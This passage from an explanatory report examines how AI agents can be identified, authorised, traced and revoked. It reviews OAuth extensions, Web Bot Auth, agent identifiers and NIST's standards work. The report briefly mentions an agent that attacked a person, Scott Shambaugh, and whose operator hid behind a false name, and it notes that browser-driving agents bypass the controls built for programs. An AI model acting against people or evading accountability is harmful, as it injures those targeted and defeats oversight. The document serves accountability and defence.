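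Consumers need a simpler way to identify their agents. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is working on agent credentials that would be tied to a user's identity, though NIST describes this work as early. A shop could then confirm that a real account holder had authorised the agent. NIST warns that people will keep giving agents their passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

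The digital identity wallets that European governments are building could identify the human in this link. EU law requires member states to offer the wallets by the end of 2026, and people will be able to use them to present signed statements about themselves. The wallets identify their holders, but they would still need a standard way for a holder to authorise an agent.

### What it may do

OAuth's scopes are often too coarse for an agent's task. One remedy is an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets an application describe the access it wants in structured fields. For Alice's claim, the request might contain:

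```
{
  "type": "expense_claim",
  "actions": ["file"],
  "maximum_gbp": 300,
  "pay_to": "account_on_record"
}
```

Alice can now approve one kind of claim up to £300 instead of everything that "file claims" allows. But the claims system has to recognize and enforce these fields, and another company's system might use different names or have no way to limit the amount. The extension provides a format but not the shared vocabulary for tasks that Surapani and colleagues found missing.

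Two other specifications concern the rules behind each access decision. AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, gives services a common way to query a separate policy system about whether to allow a request. A company could then change a rule once and have it apply to every participating service. Next Generation Access Control represents users, resources and policies as a graph and can update permissions when something happens, which is partly why Booth and colleagues consider it suitable for agents. If someone has written the rule for it, the system could remove the pay agent's access to the bank's portal as soon as somebody closes the payment investigation, directly addressing privilege creep.

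The Identity Assertion grant deals with access to services outside the company. Suppose the expenses agent needs Alice's bookings from a travel site. Usually, she would sign in to the site and approve the connection herself, and her employer might never learn of it. The grant would work as follows:

1. Alice signs in to her employer's identity provider, which issues proof of the sign-in.
2. The agent gives that proof back to the identity provider and requests access to the travel site.
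3. The provider checks the company's policy and, if it permits the connection, issues a signed statement intended for the travel site.
4. The agent exchanges the statement at the travel site's authorization server for an access token.

Alice doesn't have to sign in again, and the company can see and refuse connections in one place. If she leaves, the provider can stop issuing statements, although tokens the travel site has already issued may keep working until they expire. An administrator makes the consent decision instead of Alice, which reduces consent fatigue but means she may not realise how much the agent can see. The arrangement works only if the travel site trusts her employer's identity provider. An IETF working group has adopted the grant, but it was still a draft in July 2026.

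The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to reach tools, originally had no authentication, according to South. Its developers later settled on OAuth 2.1, which covers the connection between the agent and the tool's server. But that server often has to sign in to another service, such as Salesforce, and in October 2025 companies mostly handled that step with custom code. If the code uses one shared account, the login doesn't identify the agent or the user it is acting for.

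None of these methods determines which permissions a task requires. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate "claim back my trip" into permissions before the agent requests a token, but their draft doesn't cover how to do this or what format the company's policies should take. An agent can therefore follow the draft exactly and still start work with far more access than it needs.

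### How an outsider can check

A website that receives an automated request often can't tell whether a customer sent it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, summarising comments to NIST, points out that bot detection is mostly meant to block automation and can't confirm that someone has delegated authority to a bot.

Signed web requests would at least identify the agent's operator. HTTP Message Signatures, a published IETF standard, lets software sign chosen parts of a request. Web Bot Auth, a proposal that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has promoted, applies this standard to automated visitors to websites. An operator publishes its public keys at a web address it controls. Each request from its agents includes that address and a signature, and the website fetches the key to check the signature.

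Kasselman and colleagues note that in WIMSE's version of signed requests, the field for the request's target typically covers only the path and search terms. Unless the agent also signs the site's name, an attacker could capture a signed request for "/checkout" at one shop and try it at another.

Even if Perplexity's assistant visited Amazon with a valid signature, Amazon would know only that Perplexity operated the assistant. Amazon would need something else, such as a delegated token, to know that the customer wanted the purchase.

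A service also needs a way to recognise applications it has never dealt with. Dynamic Client Registration lets any application register itself, but South warns that leaving it open to everyone produces a large number of anonymous clients. Under a newer proposal, the application's identifier is a web address where it publishes its name and other details. The service can look these up without prior registration, and the address ties the application to whoever controls the domain. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has proposed a similar Agent Name Service, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026). However, domains are cheap, and a fraudster can buy one as easily as anyone else.

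*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Each identifier would have information attached for people who deal with that instance, which could include safety certifications and whom to contact if the system malfunctions. Aviation similarly uses one record to identify a particular aircraft and others to cover every aircraft of that model. Chan and colleagues think such identifiers are most justified where an AI system could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people. If the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had had one, he could have reported the agent to somebody able to stop it, provided the operator had kept the contact details accurate.

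Other proposals are at an earlier stage. An individual draft submitted to the IETF describes a hierarchy of agent registries and an identity document for each agent. *Further considerations on AI Agent Authentication and Authorization Based on OAuth Extension*, by Yao of China Mobile (2025), proposed new OAuth procedures for networks of communicating agents. That version was also an individual draft and expired in April 2026.

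### What NIST has done so far

NIST is well placed to turn these proposals into practical advice, since US agencies and many companies already follow its guidance. In February 2026 it launched a programme on interoperability, identity and security for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues the same month and took comments until April 2.

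Booth and colleagues proposed to study agents inside organisations, which have more control over the agents and the systems they use. They excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, though later work might cover public-facing and personal agents. The project could therefore help Alice's employer manage the expenses agent, but it wouldn't help the hotel decide how to treat it. This is a sensible place to begin because companies can fix their own accounts without waiting for anyone else, but it postpones the cases where existing standards are weakest.

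The plan was to build example systems from commercial products in a laboratory and publish a guide to how they work. Possible subjects included agents for office work, security analysis and software development. Booth and colleagues also wanted to track the prompts and data that reach an agent. Identity credentials can't show which document led an agent to act, but this tracking would help an investigator find out.

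The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and Galluzzo said in a November conference listing that they had shaped a planned demonstration. NIST also issued a separate request for information on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute found a consensus among the comments on that request that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. In its reply, the OpenID Foundation (2026) attributed many of the risks to failures in governing trust, not to token formats. That fits the experience with service accounts, where a better token format wouldn't have helped the administrator find out who owned the payroll program.

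In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on October 27 as the second post in NIST's series on agent identity. NIST had said the post would cover principles for durable agent design. As a blog post, it can influence products but is not binding.

NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST now writes "SI" instead of "AI"), announces a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. NCCoE still describes the project as potential and accepts comments on a rolling basis. Companies that are registering agents now have to proceed before the guide is finished.

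### Whether to extend existing standards or start again

Kasselman et al. and NIST want to build on existing standards. An agent still reaches a database by sending it a request, as a payroll program does, so companies can use many of the same access controls for both. They already have these controls, and specialists have spent years finding the flaws in them. South fears that if each supplier invents its own agent identity system, developers will have to build a separate connection to each one, and every system will have its own weaknesses.

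But South also sees limits to the existing standards. OAuth 2.1 works well when an agent stays within one trust domain and its user is present. It may fall short when the agent works across organisations, continues after the user leaves, or serves several people at once. Existing standards would suit Alice's request for her receipts much better than they would suit an agent that serves a group chat and emails a supplier over the weekend.

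Otsuka and colleagues want to rethink agent identity from the beginning because current credentials verify the container and not what is inside it. A commenter on NIST's August post similarly objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Both points are true, but employees' accounts have the same limits and companies still find them useful.

The case for redesign is weakest for the problems that service accounts already had, because a company can retire the pay agent without deciding whether an upgraded agent is still the same agent. The case is stronger when an agent deals with outsiders. If the hotel dealt with an honest agent last month and sees the same valid key today, it can't tell from the key whether the company has replaced the model or rewritten the instructions. Evidence from the provisioning checks could help if the company shared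 it, but the hotel would have to trust what the company reported and know how to interpret it.

Otsuka and colleagues offer a research framework, so there is also no working redesign to compare with the existing standards. Comparing systems that people can already build would be more useful than further argument. SpruceID suggests that NIST test OAuth delegation against verifiable credentials that carry their own permissions, and compare their scalability, security and running costs. SpruceID probably wants its own approach to win, but the test is a good idea. To assess accountability, NIST could also measure how long a retired agent keeps any access and how many of its actions an investigator can trace to a person. Until somebody runs such a test, extending existing standards is the better choice for a company's own agents, because the company can start at once.

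### Privacy, gatekeeping and agents that never register

Identifying agents can also expose their users. If Alice's personal agent signed every request with the same key, her pharmacy and her insurer could link her visits even if neither knew her name. The agent could use a different identifier at each site, but that would make it harder to connect a series of frauds to one agent.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information as possible in tokens and limiting each token to the services that need it. They also suggest opaque tokens, which a service can't interpret until it queries the authorization server. This protects Alice's privacy from the pharmacy but may reveal each visit to the authorization server.

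Web Bot Auth can avoid some of this, because an operator can use one key for all its users. The pharmacy would learn that an OpenAI agent had visited, but not whose. If the agent later placed a fraudulent order, the pharmacy would have to ask OpenAI which user was behind it. Operators could disclose the user's identity only when the law requires it. This is probably the best balance for ordinary shopping, although it makes the operator's records a tempting target for thieves and governments.

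A second objection is that whoever checks identities can decide which agents may use the web. Amazon's attempts to keep out Perplexity's assistant and Meta's Muse show that large sites want this power. An intermediary could have it too. Cloudflare promotes Web Bot Auth and also sells bot-control tools, so a small developer's valid signature might be useless until Cloudflare or a similar company recognises it.

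The usual defense of agent authentication is that going without it may be worse, because a site that can't tell a customer's assistant from an abusive program may block both. South warns of a lockdown of the open web and argues that preventing it will require reliable authentication of web agents. This argument is plausible, but signatures also make it easier for a site to block a competitor's agent and admit everyone else's. Standards can limit the damage by letting anyone publish a key on their own domain without joining a central registry. Whether a dominant shop may refuse a customer's agent is a question for competition and consumer law.

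The most obvious weakness is that dishonest operators won't register. An operator can run an agent on their own computer under a false name, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. South adds that agents that directly operate a browser's screen bypass the controls built for programs. If Alice is signed in to a shop, such an agent can click the buttons without requesting a token.

An example with made-up numbers shows when identification would still help. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 visits from people each day, 1,000 from honest agents and 100 from malicious ones, and 90% of the honest agents start signing their requests.

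| Visitors the shop has to judge | Malicious share before signing | Malicious share among unsigned visits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only, if the shop can recognise automation | 9% | 50% |
| Everyone, if agents look like people | 0.90% | 0.98% |

Signing is very informative if the shop can recognise automation, because the unsigned agents are then a small and suspicious group. If it can't, the malicious agents stay hidden among 10,000 people and signing barely helps. The shop could ask every visitor to prove that they are human, but that would extend the privacy problem from agents to everyone.

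Identification works better as a condition for risky actions than as a rule for the whole web. A shop might let any visitor read product pages but require a signed credential before an agent can spend more than £500. An unregistered agent could still pretend to be a customer, but it would have to get past the checks on the customer's account and payment. Chan and colleagues similarly expect services to encourage adoption by making access depend on an identifier. Such conditions would not have stopped MJ Rathbun from publishing a blog post on a site that did not require identification.

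### Which problems each proposal addresses

The proposals are strongest on attribution, and several would make it much easier to narrow or withdraw access. Ownership is the largest gap. Some can identify a company or user, but none requires a company to replace a sponsor who leaves. The proposals also don't require a company to remove permissions that an agent has stopped using.

| Proposal | Privilege creep | Attribution | Ownership | Revocation | Multi-hop delegation |
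|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues' draft | Partly, through narrow tokens | Agent and user | Only if the company adds a check | Short lifetimes, optional notices | Through token exchange and Transaction Tokens |
| Identity Assertion grant | Partly, through central policy | User and application | No | Stops new grants, but old tokens can last | Access to another service, not a full chain |
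| Rich Authorization Requests | At the start, not over time | Records what the user approved | No | No | No |
| DIDs with verifiable credentials | If credentials are narrow and expire | Keyholder and issuer | Can name a legal person | Through expiry or a cancellation check | Possible, if each party trusts the issuers |
| Legal-entity identifiers | No | Company | Company, not the sponsor | Covers proof of identity, not access | No |
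| FIDO's work on agents | No | Agent and user | User | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| Web Bot Auth | No | Operator | Operator, if its domain is traceable | Operator can withdraw its key | No |
| *IDs for AI Systems* | No | Instance | Can list a contact | Shows whom to ask for a shutdown | No |
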